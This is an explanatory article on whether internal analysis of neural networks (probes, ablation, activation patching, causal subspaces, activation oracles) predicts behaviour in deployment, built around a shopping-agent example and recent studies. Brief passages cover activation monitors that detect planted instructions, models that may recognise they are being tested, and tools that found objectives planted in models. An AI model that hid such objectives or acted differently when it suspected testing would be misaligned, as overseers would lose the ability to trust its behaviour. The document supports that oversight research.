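# Whether internal analysis of a neural network predicts its behaviour in deployment

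## A network and the loop it is deployed in

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called weights, that nobody wrote by hand. A training process adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network's outputs fit a body of examples or score well on a task. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have billions of weights. Designers choose the training process but not the weights it produces, so they often cannot tell in advance what a finished network will do. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out by studying the network's internal workings.

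One of the field's aims is prediction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms either to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. People who deploy networks need such predictions most, and in deployment a network's outputs can affect its later inputs. A chatbot's answer shapes the user's next question, and a driving network's steering changes what its camera records next. Behaviour in deployment therefore depends on both the network and the surroundings that respond to it, but internal analysis (any study of weights or activations, as opposed to inputs and outputs alone) directly examines only the network.

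### Weights, activations and outputs

The weights normally stay fixed while a network runs. What changes from input to input is the activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, text enters as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token gets a vector, a long list of numbers. The layers of the network then revise these vectors in turn. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the revision as a sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

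r(ℓ) = r(ℓ−1) + Attention(r(ℓ−1)) + MLP(r′(ℓ))

Here r(ℓ) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position separately, starting from r′(ℓ), the vectors with attention's output added. Because each part adds its output to a running total, researchers can ask how much any one part contributed. After the last layer, the network produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one.

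Anyone who holds the weights can inspect all of these numbers, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain, but still far short of understanding the network. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*, where a full map of the neurons and their connections was not enough to describe how the nervous system produces behaviour. The parallel is loose because nobody can run a wiring map, whereas anyone with a network's weights can run it on any input and observe the output. This makes predictions easier to check, but it also means that a useful prediction must offer something that running the network does not.

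### Two recurrences

Let h(t) be the network's internal state at step t, and e(t) the state of its environment, meaning everything outside the network that its outputs affect and that supplies its inputs. The network receives an observation o(t) of the environment and takes an action a(t), which depends on the observation and on its own state. Then

h(t+1) = f(o(t), h(t))

e(t+1) = T(e(t), a(t))

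The function f is the network with its weights, and T is the rule its surroundings follow, including any randomness. Interpretability studies f. The weights may contain an approximate model of T learned in training, but T itself is outside the network.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use nearly this notation in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* for networks that carry a memory from step to step as they navigate mazes and simple video games. They combine the two halves into one state, (e(t), h(t)), and analyse how it evolves. Their reason is that most existing explanations of such networks account for single actions and reveal little about strategies that unfold over many.

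Suppose a customer asks an agent, a language model that can operate a web browser, to buy a black office chair for under $150. The environment is the shop's software and stock, the page on display, the basket, and the other shoppers who may buy the last chair. The observation is the text of the current page, the action is a click or a typed search, and T determines which page comes next.

A developer could test this agent in an open loop, where the inputs are fixed in advance, by saving a thousand shop pages, showing them to the model one at a time and recording which button it would press on each. In a closed loop, the network's outputs help determine its later inputs, so each press brings up the next page. The weights are the same in both settings, but the inputs can be very different. An agent that misreads a delivery charge in the closed loop may end up on a checkout page with the wrong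 chair in the basket, and the saved pages may not include a page like that.

Language models sit inside several loops at once. In the shortest loop, the software draws a token, appends it to the input and feeds the longer text back into the model. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) applies control theory, the engineering study of how to drive a system towards a target, to this process. It defines a language model as a discrete-time system whose state is a text that grows one token at a time, and the definition also covers written-out reasoning, document retrieval and chat. For a plain transformer, the memory h(t) is the text so far, along with stored activations that the text and the weights determine. Even a chatbot answering one question with no tools is in a small closed loop, and an unlucky early word can commit it to a bad answer.

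That loop sits inside a slower one, in which users reply and tools return results. *When control meets large language models* (2026) reviews attempts to treat the whole arrangement as a dynamical system that links the model's internal representations to control loops outside it. The slowest loop goes through training. A company may use records of a model's conversations to update it or train its successor, which changes f itself. Barez and colleagues point out that once a model is updated, existing test results describe an earlier snapshot, and that the mechanism behind a behaviour can change without a change in measured performance. Similarly, an explanation of a model's internals that researchers validated on one version may not hold for the next.

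### The instruments

Some tools only read activations. A probe, for example, is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to detect a property from the activations. For the shopping agent, a probe might detect whether the chair on the page is over budget. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it, because the information may not affect later layers.

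A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of a very large dictionary, and then rebuilds the original activations from those features. The standard version minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the activation vector, z the list of feature strengths and D(z) the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, and the second penalises total feature activity, which keeps most features at zero. The hope is that each feature will match something a person can name, such as "discount". A feature with a sensible name may still play no part in the output.

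With other tools, researchers change activations and observe the effect. Ablation disables a component, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average, to see what depends on it. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. A researcher could run the shopping agent on a page where the chair costs $190, then again with one layer's activations copied from a run where it costs $140. If the agent now presses "buy", that layer carries price information that the decision depends on. Steering replaces the activations h with h + αv, where v is a chosen vector and α sets the strength. Often v is the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. If the model refuses one set and answers the other, steering with v can make refusals more or less likely.

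A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a recognisable computation. The standard example is a circuit that completes repeated sequences, so that after A B C A B the network should produce C. One attention head, a unit within the attention part of a layer, copies information about each token to the next position, so C's position holds a trace of B. At the second B, a head in a later layer attends to the position with that trace and raises the probability of C. These heads are enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer model without MLPs, but the mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

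A circuit is causally faithful to the degree that it consists of the components that produce the behaviour. Researchers test this by disabling the circuit and by running it with the rest of the network replaced. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that most discovery methods explain the choice of one particular token. An agent may need thousands of tokens to complete a single task, such as buying a chair.

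### Five kinds of prediction

"Predicting behaviour" can mean at least five things, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

| Prediction of | Example for the shopping agent |
|---|---|
| The answer to a given input | On this saved page, it will add the third chair to the basket. |
| The rule followed on unseen inputs | On any results page, it picks the cheapest chair that fits the request. |
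| The effect of changing an input | Without the "bestseller" badge on the third chair, it would pick a different one. |
| A whole trajectory | It will search twice, open four product pages, reject one chair over its delivery charge and buy another for $139. |
| How often a kind of behaviour occurs in use | It will exceed the customer's budget in about 2 of every 1,000 orders. |

The easiest predictions to score are those about a network's answers to given inputs. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) uses only a language model's activations on the prompt to forecast its activations during the answer, then applies probes to the forecast to predict the answer's behaviour. On prompts held out from training, one version beat direct prediction from the prompt's activations in all four groups of cases, though some of the gains were small. The prediction is made before the model produces the first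 word of its answer, but after the prompt is fixed.

Rules are harder to identify, because different rules can agree on every page anybody has tested. If the shop always sorts by price, lowest first, "pick the cheapest" and "pick the first" give the same clicks. The two rules can give different clicks under distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which someone trained or studied the network and those it receives later. For an agent that has only been given pages sorted by price, saved pages from the same shop are in-distribution, while pages from a shop that sorts by popularity are out-of-distribution. Internal analysis could be useful here, since it might reveal which rule the network computes before a new kind of page does.

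*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the effect of changing an input. The language model Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. Given 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses; in the original case, it gave the range as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b but left the arithmetic unchanged, the model made the error in 1 of 30 responses, as an explanation that attributes the error to the parameter names would predict.

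A trajectory is the sequence of states, inputs and actions that one run of the loop produces, and predicting it requires T as well as f. Small errors may also accumulate. A predictor that is right about each click 95% of the time, with independent errors, predicts every click in a 20-click session correctly only about 36% of the time. Whether an early deviation grows or fades depends on the coupled system and can be measured. Li and colleagues ran pairs of near-identical executions, one with a tiny disturbance, and computed the average exponential rate at which the two separated. Once their trained networks had settled into a task, the rate was mostly negative, meaning that the disturbed run returned to its old path, whereas randomly initialised networks gave positive rates. Those networks were repeating a single task, however, and a shopping agent that clicks "buy" on the wrong chair has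 no comparable tendency to return to the right one.

It is possible to predict how often a behaviour will occur without predicting any individual case, just as an insurer can forecast the number of house fires without knowing which houses will burn. The rate of a behaviour is the sum, over all situations, of how common each situation is times the chance of the behaviour in it. Internal analysis may help estimate that chance, but how common each situation is depends on customers and shops. It can also change in response to the agent. If sellers learn that the agent favours badges, for example, more chairs will have badges.

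### Uplift as the standard of comparison

Suppose a probe predicts the agent's purchases with 90% accuracy. That sounds like a success for internal analysis until somebody reads the transcript, the visible record of inputs, outputs and written reasoning, and finds the agent writing "the third chair looks best" just before it clicks. A fair test asks for uplift, the gain in predictive accuracy from a tool over the same predictor without it. Barez and colleagues give the version for human readers as a formula:

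utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

Karvonen and colleagues apply the same standard to an AI predictor. The predictor reads a transcript and estimates whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. It does this with or without tools that read the model's activations, including some that describe them in words.

The choice of baseline can completely change how useful internal analysis appears. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to detect when a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Qwen3-14B, a monitor that read activations from the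 original run reached 0.96, and one that read activations from a replay, with the whole conversation packed into a single user message, reached 0.95. Across all settings, the original activations improved AUC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. Most of the information the monitors used could therefore be recovered without the computation that had produced the answer.

Running the model is the other baseline, and often the stronger one. To learn whether the badge matters, one can delete it and run the agent thirty times. Karvonen and colleagues concede this about their own test, and they barred their predictor from editing prompts or intervening on activations because that would be running the experiment, or nearly so. The same caution applies to evidence from ablation, patching and steering. Each result records what an altered network did on one input, and it becomes a prediction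 only when somebody extends it to a case nobody has run.

Running the agent also has limits. A live shop changes between runs, and real orders cost money. Rare behaviour takes many trials to rule out. To be 95% confident that the agent overspends in fewer than one order in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 independent test orders under conditions of real use, with no overspending in any of them. Runs cannot settle some questions, such as whether a model acted as it did because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues think internal tools are most valuable for such questions, where no other method can check the answer. The lack of another check also makes it hard to know how far to trust the tools there.

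## Predicting answers to unseen inputs from internal patterns

If an agent has only seen pages that list the cheapest chair first, we can't tell from its clicks whether it is choosing the cheapest chair or the first one. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied a small version of this problem in which they could always check the answer. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as true or false, using only strings on which two different rules agree. They then used each network's activations on strings where the rules agree to try to predict which rule it would follow where they disagree.

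### Two rules that agree on the training data

Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The counting rule labels the string true if

o(n) = c(n)

The nesting rule requires this as well, and also that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones along the way:

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

The string `())(()` separates the two:

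| j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| o(j) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| c(j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so the counting rule gives "true". By the third symbol, it has two closing parentheses and only one opening one, so the nesting rule gives "false". Li and colleagues kept all strings like this out of training. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules, like `(())()`, and half satisfied neither, like `())))(`.

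The networks had one to three layers and differed in their number of attention heads, their random seeds and their weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, and no test on such strings could have revealed how differently they would label 1,000 strings where the rules disagree. Sixty-six networks, nearly all with a single layer, labelled every one of these strings true, as the counting rule does. Another 28, all with two or three layers, labelled at least 90% of them false, as the nesting rule does. Eighteen one-layer networks used a cruder rule based only on whether the first symbol opens or closes. They cannot have relied on that rule for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. Many of the remaining networks gave results between those of the counting and nesting rules.

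### Reading the rule from attention

Each network gives its answer at a marker placed after the last symbol, so Li and colleagues measured how strongly each attention head attended from that marker to each earlier position. Some heads separated the positions by the nesting condition. For such a head, there is a threshold t such that its attention to position j is at least t either exactly when o(j) < c(j) or exactly when o(j) ≥ c(j). On the string above, a head of the first kind would give attention of at least t only to position 3. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it separated positions in one of these two ways on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position.

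They predicted that a network with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on new strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head gave answers that matched the nesting rule on more than half of the new strings. However, only 68% of the networks whose answers matched the rule this often had a hierarchical head. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can check nesting with almost uniform attention, so a network can follow the rule without any visible pattern of this kind.

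Depth and weight decay strongly affect which rule a network learns, so the training settings alone can support a good guess. When Li and colleagues fitted predictors on 150 networks and tested them on the other 120, training settings reached an AUC of 0.95, against 0.85 for the hierarchical-head rule. The order reversed when they held out every network that shared a particular combination of depth and weight decay. Training settings then fell to 0.54, close to chance, while the head rule still reached 0.73. Internal analysis was therefore most useful when there was no track record for networks trained in the same way. However, Li and colleagues needed a large population of networks to establish that the head was predictive, and nobody trains hundreds of copies of a commercial language model.

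The second experiment used 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. Training sentences such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" fit two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" The models each had about 19 million weights and differed essentially only in their random seeds, so their training settings could not reveal which rule each would follow. To predict this, the researchers checked whether a model had an attention head in its first three layers that put more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences.

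Fifty-nine of the 79 models had such a head. Of those, 76% favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences, and 85% of all the models that favoured the rule had the head. These figures imply that about 53 models favoured the rule, so always guessing it would have been right 67% of the time. Predicting from the head raises this to about 72%. The AUC was 0.76. The head helps predict behaviour in this setting too, but much less than the 96% in the first experiment might suggest.

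### Heads that hinder the rule they predict

The natural explanation is that hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. If hierarchical heads carry out the rule, this ablation should make networks follow it less closely.

The effect of ablation depended on the type of head. A violation-detecting head always attends more to the positions that break the nesting condition. A sign-matching head does so only if the last symbol also breaks the condition, and otherwise attends more to the other positions. Among networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type. Ablation lowered accuracy under the nesting rule in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but raised it in networks with sign-matching heads. The same pattern appeared when the researchers ablated one head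 at a time, and when they used each head's average attention instead of uniform attention. A sign-matching head is thus good evidence that a network will follow the nesting rule, even though the head itself lowers accuracy under that rule.

For the ablation comparison, however, the researchers sorted heads by what they did on the new strings, and a head's role can change between familiar and new strings. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on new ones. When the researchers instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to lower nesting accuracy for both types. The reversal therefore comes from the heads that still match signs on new strings. An investigator who had only familiar strings could have used the heads to predict the rule, but could not have known which heads would later hinder it.

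The effect of ablation on familiar strings was also a poor guide to its effect on new ones. It reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the correlation between a network's change in accuracy on familiar strings and its change on new ones was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup circuits that compensate for a missing mechanism on familiar data but become unreliable on other data. If so, a finding that ablating a component has no effect may hold only for the data used in the test. In the question-forming models, the presence of certain heads had predictive value, but ablating them changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point.

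No one has explained why a network would develop a head that hinders its own rule. Weight decay, which tends to remove leftovers from early training, made sign-matching heads more common, so Li and colleagues reject the idea that the heads are such leftovers. They conjecture that the heads are either by-products of learning to nest or mechanisms that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They also cite genetics, where researchers can link red hair to a patient's response to painkillers without supposing that the hair causes the response. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) made the point in the title of an earlier workshop version, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*.

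### Locating a causal variable

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion weights, and tried to predict whether its answers would be correct after a change to the prompt that should make no difference. The most reliable predictors were features with a causal role in producing the answer.

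In one task, Huang and colleagues give the model questions such as "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $7." A correct procedure is to check whether the price is above the lower limit (call this result L) and whether it is below the upper limit (U), then answer "yes" if both are true. They took this account of the model's procedure from earlier research, and then had to find where L and U are in the activations.

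A variable of this kind is usually spread over many activations, so the researchers used distributed alignment search, a method that learns a subspace, meaning a small set of directions in the space of activations.

1. Run the model on a base question, such as the one above. L and U are both true, and the model answers "yes".
2. Run it on a source question, such as whether a $6 item costs between $8 and $12. Now L is false and U is true.
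3. Run the base question again, but replace the part of its activations that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part from the source run.
4. Compare the new answer with the one the account predicts. With L false and U true, the model should now answer "no", although the text of the base question has not changed.

If h(base) and h(source) are the two activation vectors and the rows of the matrix W are the directions of the subspace, at right angles to each other and of length one, step 3 sets

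h(new) = h(base) + WᵀW (h(source) − h(base))

Training adjusts only W, not the language model, so that the swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible. It uses about 10,000 pairs of questions that the model had answered correctly. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compare the procedure to debugging, where a programmer pauses two runs of a program at the same line, copies one variable's value from the second run into the first, and checks whether the first run then gives the output that the new value calls for. The procedure is activation patching, described in the previous section, confined to a learned subspace. For the price task, the swaps worked best at the item's price, in layers 8 to 10 for one check and layers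 11 to 12 for the other.

Someone has to describe the procedure before the search can start. The search also assumes that the model represents each variable linearly, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that language models do not always do so.

### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Huang and colleagues then replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. The arithmetic stayed the same, but the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. They wanted to identify the wrong answers without knowing the right ones.

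Counterfactual simulation checks whether the model has computed L and U in the usual way. Suppose the model answers "yes" to a question in lira. If it reached that answer by the usual procedure, L must be true. The researchers copy the contents of L's subspace from the lira run into runs on k dollar questions that the model is known to answer correctly. One of these might involve an item that is too cheap, so that L was false, U was true and the answer was "no". With a true L copied in, the answer should become "yes". The score is the share of reruns that give the predicted answer:

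score = (1/k) × (number of reruns whose answer matches the prediction)

Huang and colleagues check U separately in the same way. A low score means the lira question did not produce a usable value in the usual place. The model then probably produced its answer some other way, and they assume that such answers are more often wrong.

Value probing does not require the reruns. The researchers use questions the model answered correctly to train a linear classifier that reads the variable's value from its subspace. For a new question, the score is the highest probability the classifier gives to any value. If the activations lie close to the boundary between "true" and "false", neither value gets a high probability, and the method predicts an error. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which can be scarce when a model is usually right.

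The comparison included two other methods, confidence and a correctness probe. Confidence uses the probabilities the model gives to its own output tokens. A correctness probe is a classifier trained on right and wrong answers, and the usual version reads activations at the last token of the prompt. On dollar questions, that probe had an AUC of 0.955, against 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. On lira questions, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation to 0.856. The probe had evidently learned something that correlates with errors when prices are in dollars but not when the currency symbol changes.

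The other four tasks were to give the name that appears only once in a sentence, name a city's country, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. Each task had two kinds of change. The table gives AUCs for one change per task, using the best version of any method that has several.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at last prompt token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
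|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range: lira for dollars | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Unrepeated name: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| City's country: sample cities all from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions: extra option reading "The correct answer is A" | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

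Counterfactual simulation ranked first on eight of the ten changes and improved average AUC across all ten by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was much less reliable and often performed worse than confidence, so locating the right variable does not by itself guarantee good predictions.

Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence grew as changes to the prompt reduced the model's accuracy. In the country task, the prompt includes two worked examples. When both came from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation predicted errors equally well, scoring 0.933 and 0.932. When both came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and confidence's score fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.931. The advantage was small where the researchers knew little about the model's procedure. Exam questions in law and algebra, for example,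 share little except their multiple-choice format, and confidence was slightly ahead on the unaltered questions, at 0.810 against 0.785.

### Prediction with and without causal faithfulness

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably predict what it will do. Li and colleagues found a feature that predicts which rule a network learned, even though the feature works against that rule. Both sets of results can be right, partly because they concern different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared many networks. A sign-matching head reflects how training turned out, so it can indicate which rule a network learned whatever the head itself does. Huang and colleagues compared many questions put to one network. A component that is present for every question cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, so the prediction has to use some aspect of the activations that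 varies with the question. A feature that affects the answer is less likely to lose its connection with correctness when the wording changes.

Li and colleagues also predict earlier than Huang and colleagues do, before the network has processed any new strings. Huang and colleagues read activations from the new question itself, and counterfactual simulation normally uses the model's answer too, so it is closer to error detection than to forecasting. It is still useful because running a model reveals its answer but not whether the answer is correct.

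The two papers' evidence on causal faithfulness is compatible, and together it shows that a causal role is neither necessary nor sufficient for prediction. Huang and colleagues show that causal features predicted better than others on the same questions, but this does not mean that other features cannot predict. Some of their causal features, found in early-layer activations, gave nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy but were poor guides to correctness, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

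It matters a lot for intervention, however. If a developer tried to stop a network from following the nesting rule by disabling the sign-matching heads that predict it, the network would follow the rule more strongly. Li and colleagues accept that a pattern can be useful for prediction without being a guide to intervention. They call their position instrumentalist, after the view in philosophy of science that the purpose of a theory is to predict observations, not to describe hidden reality.

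Their correlation of 0.24 is still a reason for caution about methods like that of Huang and colleagues, which locate a mechanism on familiar data and rely on it elsewhere. Counterfactual simulation partly guards against this problem because it tests whether the new question has produced a working value. But each rerun finishes on a familiar dollar question, so if the lira sign disturbs a step after L and U, the reruns may all work as expected even though the original answer is wrong.

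### Follow-ups on code and olympiad problems

Campos and colleagues tried both of Huang and colleagues' methods on a more practical problem. They had two larger open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then give a yes-or-no verdict on whether each program was correct. The verdicts were mediocre, with balanced accuracies between 57% and 74%. The researchers wanted to predict which verdicts to trust, including for programs in a different programming language from the one used to train the predictor.

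The result held for Qwen3-Coder. When the programming language changed, an ordinary probe's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67, while the two causal methods, value probing and counterfactual simulation, fell only to 0.73. The learned subspace was responsible, since random subspaces of the same size scored between 0.48 and 0.61. On gpt-oss-20b, neither causal method significantly outperformed the best alternative. When the tasks changed from algorithmic puzzles to everyday programming, every trained predictor for Qwen3-Coder fell below 0.5, while simple confidence scored 0.55. The trained predictors' success on Qwen3-Coder after the language change also came partly from recognising hard problems, since they scored only about 0.62 when comparing programs written for the same problem.

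The gpt-oss-20b results also show that a subspace can control a verdict without helping to predict whether the verdict is correct. In some layers, swapping the subspace changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, yet value probing there predicted correctness no better than with a random subspace. The subspace held the verdict, which can be stored equally well whether it is right or wrong.

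Interventions can also measure how much disturbance an answer can withstand. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) found that, on five question-answering datasets, correct answers survived larger internal disturbances on average than incorrect ones. The method needs no labelled examples of right and wrong answers, but the strength of the effect varied between models and tasks.

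A public competition now tests such predictions on harder problems. Its organisers, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, describe it in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) and cite Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues as precedents. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem and a language model that solves it, and must predict whether the model would still succeed on altered versions of the problem. In the organisers' first trials, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, a probe on the last input token reached 58%, and a classifier that used signs of uncertainty during the model's written reasoning reached 69%. The competition's workshop is due in December 2026.

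One entry shows that such a prediction can succeed without revealing much about a mechanism. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) trained probes to estimate from the activations on a problem how long a reference model would reason about it, and predicted that answers to easier problems would survive. This prediction was correct in 28 of 34 labelled cases from four small models, compared with 24 for predictions based on the length of the problem's text and 18 for a fixed guess for each model. The margin was smaller on the small-model track's hidden validation cases, with 10 of 14 correct against 9 for fixed guesses. The researchers had chosen the direction of the prediction after looking at the 34 cases. On a different set of problems, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.35 and the relation reversed, with answers to harder problems more likely to survive.

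Two further findings suggest why. Whenever the organisers had labelled two models on the same problem, the labels agreed, so robustness in this sample seems to be a property of the problem, which the activations merely help to measure. And when Ishraq and colleagues steered one model along the probe's direction, the probe's later readings changed but the length of the model's reasoning did not. They tried only one layer and one strength, so the direction could still play a causal role. As with the sign-matching heads, prediction did not require a demonstrated mechanism, but here nothing indicated when the prediction would fail. Ishraq and colleagues also report that much of the organisers' 58% came from picking the best layer after seeing the scores, since the average layer scored 50%.

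Prompts can contain much of the same information as activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that, in small language models, activations improved predictions of correctness over prompt features by at most about three percentage points.

### Fixed inputs

All of these experiments are open-loop, meaning that a network's outputs don't affect its later inputs, except that a language model reads its own earlier words. The researchers also knew what kind of new inputs to expect. Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules before they looked inside any network, and Huang and colleagues selected changes that don't alter the correct procedure.

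There is no such assurance in a closed loop, because the network's own actions help create the unfamiliar inputs. If a shop switches currencies, the shopping agent faces much the same change as in the price task, and a check on its price comparison might well catch the errors. But if the agent has put the wrong chair in the basket and reached the checkout page, it should go back and remove the chair rather than compare prices. A variable located on product pages may be computed perfectly there without helping to predict whether the agent will remove the chair.

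Campos and colleagues used 16 reruns to score each verdict by counterfactual simulation. At that rate, checking every click in a 20-click session would take 320 extra runs. To prevent a mistake from affecting the next page, each check would have to finish before its click.

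## Whether reading activations adds to reading the transcript

Counterfactual simulation can check an answer only if someone can already describe the procedure the model should follow. When a model does something odd, there is usually no such description. If the shopping agent keeps choosing chairs with metal legs, its developer first has to work out which part of the prompt or page is responsible. Several tools now turn activations into words that a person or another AI system can search for the cause. But the developer may be able to guess the cause by reading the transcript. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues reported that three such tools did not help an AI predictor that already had the transcript. Similar tools had previously helped to uncover secrets and objectives that researchers had planted in models, so their value seems to depend heavily on the task.

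### Three ways to turn activations into words

The features of a sparse autoencoder come without names, so a language model usually reads passages in which a feature is strongly active and writes a label for it, such as "discounted prices". A reader then gets a list of labels for each token. The list can only include concepts that the autoencoder learned as features.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by training copies of the models they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and a row of placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers take its activations h at each placeholder and add a vector v from the model under study, scaled to the same length as h:

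h(new) = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle never receives the text that produced v. The researchers train it on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle answers questions about a model's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or gives the words just before or after the point where the researchers took the activations.

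A natural-language autoencoder can learn without any such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training pushes both to make ĥ as close to h as possible, because a description that allows h to be rebuilt should contain much of the information in h. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

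FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require descriptions to be true or even readable. To keep them readable, the researchers first train the verbaliser on summaries of texts. It still makes false statements about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

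Some descriptions capture information that affects the output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit and related words with a mouse and its equivalents, converted both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". However, describing each activation takes around 500 tokens of output, and the researchers consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

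### The CHIVE experiment

To test these tools, Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline that collects many natural behaviours and reliable evidence about what affects them. For the evaluation, the model under study answered 4,714 prompts 30 times each. Most of the prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of them. It also wrote a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response showed the behaviour.

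An investigator agent then looked for the cause by editing the prompt. It ran 5 to 15 experiments per behaviour, each with 30 new responses in the evaluation runs. A separate model answered the same yes-or-no question about every response, and an AI judge scored how well the experiments supported the investigator's explanation. A full investigation cost about $1.90.

Gemma-3-27B's mistake about the range of randomNum(max, min), described in the first section, is one of the behaviours CHIVE found. Renaming the parameters nearly eliminated the error, but the investigator also tested several rival explanations.

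| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| Parameters renamed a and b | 3% |
| Parameters renamed range and offset | 20% |
| Parameters renamed upper and lower | 57% |
| Function shown without the surrounding script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
| Model asked to look for bugs | 43% |

The surrounding script evidently makes no difference, and even a comment explaining the arithmetic barely helps. The error is common when the names suggest upper and lower limits.

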